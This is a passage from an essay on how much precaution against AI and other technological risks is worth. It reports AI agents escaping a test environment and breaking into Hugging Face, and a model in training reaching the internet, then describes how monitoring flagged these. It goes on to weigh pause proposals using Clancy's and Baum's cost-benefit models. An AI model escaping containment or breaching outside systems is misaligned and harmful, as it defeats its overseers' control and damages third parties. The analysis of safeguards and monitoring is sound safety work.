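By then OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, an incident the company treats as separate from the evidence about Astra. Serious harm came before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so we can't rely on a threshold for the worst harms being met before lesser ones occur.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate work as misuse, and may slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

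The evidence since then is more encouraging. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test was generous because the designers already knew about the incident, so a real case in September is better evidence. When a model in training got onto the internet through a misconfigured system, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This response was fast enough to stop a long intrusion, but not a harm that takes only one quick action.

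In September OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety. On 30 November it proposed that all leading developers have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports. One aim is to keep cautious companies from losing out to reckless ones. Requiring developers to prove their safeguards beforehand would fix the main weakness in the Astra case. However, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal doesn't specify exactly where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the test.

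### What delay costs

Precautions that slow research also delay its benefits. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks how dangerous science would have to be before the world was better off pausing it for a year.

A simplified version imagines a parent who can delay, by one year, the science that lets small groups engineer deadly viruses. Once that science exists, everyone faces an extra chance d of dying each year. A delay spares the parent's child one year of this danger. If the child would have died in that year, the parent loses a future grandchild too, so a year of science costs 2d lifetimes on average. But it also improves the grandchild's lifetime welfare by about 0.125 percent through higher income and 0.261 percent through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

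2d = 0.125% + 0.261%, so d ≈ 0.19%

In a more realistic version of the model, the break-even point is about 0.13 percent, or more than 10 million extra deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people. Clancy compares this with forecasts from a tournament of superforecasters and specialists. The superforecasters' answers imply about 0.002 percent, or 170,000 deaths a year, and the specialists' imply about 0.04 percent, or 3 million. Pausing science would do more harm than good on either forecast, although only 14 of the specialists worked on biosecurity.

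The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The specialists' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 4,400 once the dangerous period begins, and the superforecasters' imply 1 in 625,000. A pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of life for everyone now alive, using the specialists' figure, or about 19,000 to 91,000 years, using the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but nobody can yet check which group is right.

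Pausing all of science is also a very blunt precaution. If a narrower rule also delayed the danger by a year but gave up only 1 percent of the benefits, the break-even point in the parent's case would fall to about 0.002 percent. The rule would then roughly break even on the superforecasters' numbers and be clearly worthwhile on the specialists'. Such a rule may be hard to design. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them for long. If the dangerous knowledge is already public, a pause gives up the benefits of science without delaying the danger.

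In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) looks at technologies that could greatly improve life but might also destroy civilisation. He compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was dying and couldn't afford treatment might reasonably agree. The right decision therefore depends on both how dangerous the technology is and how bad life would be without it.

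Baum's main example is cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. The particles last only about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or an epidemic stopped the work, temperatures would rise rapidly just when people were least able to cope. Baum cites estimates that the chance of a nuclear war is between 0.1 and 1 percent a year. At those rates, if the cooling had to continue for 300 years, the chance of at least one such war would be between 26 and 95 percent.

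Baum suggests that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not the sudden warming that would follow an interruption, it may be best never to start, however unlikely an interruption is. That goes too far, because a one-in-a-billion chance of collapse would then outweigh any amount of suffering from ordinary warming. It is also hard to reconcile with his own point that refusing a technology can be dangerous. If an advanced AI had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60 percent chance of dying out without it, refusing to build the AI would be the riskier choice.

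Some useful technologies avoid this dilemma. Baum thinks more efficient use of energy and water lowers the risk of environmental disaster and often saves money, so people can pursue it without first settling how much risk is acceptable.

### How much precaution is worth buying?

A precaution is worth its price, on average, if

cost < reduction in the chance of catastrophe × size of the loss

The argument about thresholds and repeated attempts doesn't provide any of these three numbers. It can show that a clean record doesn't rule out a serious risk, but the risk may also be tiny.

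A rough estimate of a risk is sometimes enough to justify a precaution. Suppose an engineered epidemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and a precaution would halve its annual chance. Righetti estimates that chance at between 0.15 and 13 percent if a future AI greatly helps attackers. The precaution would then be worth between $7.5 billion and $650 billion a year. A $1 billion programme to check who orders dangerous DNA would be worth its cost anywhere in that range, but whether a $100 billion programme would be depends on the true figure.

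Better evidence could narrow the range, but it can't settle what to count as a harm. Two people who agree on every probability may still disagree about a surveillance programme because one cares more about privacy. They may also disagree about how bad extinction would be because one gives more weight to people who haven't been born yet.
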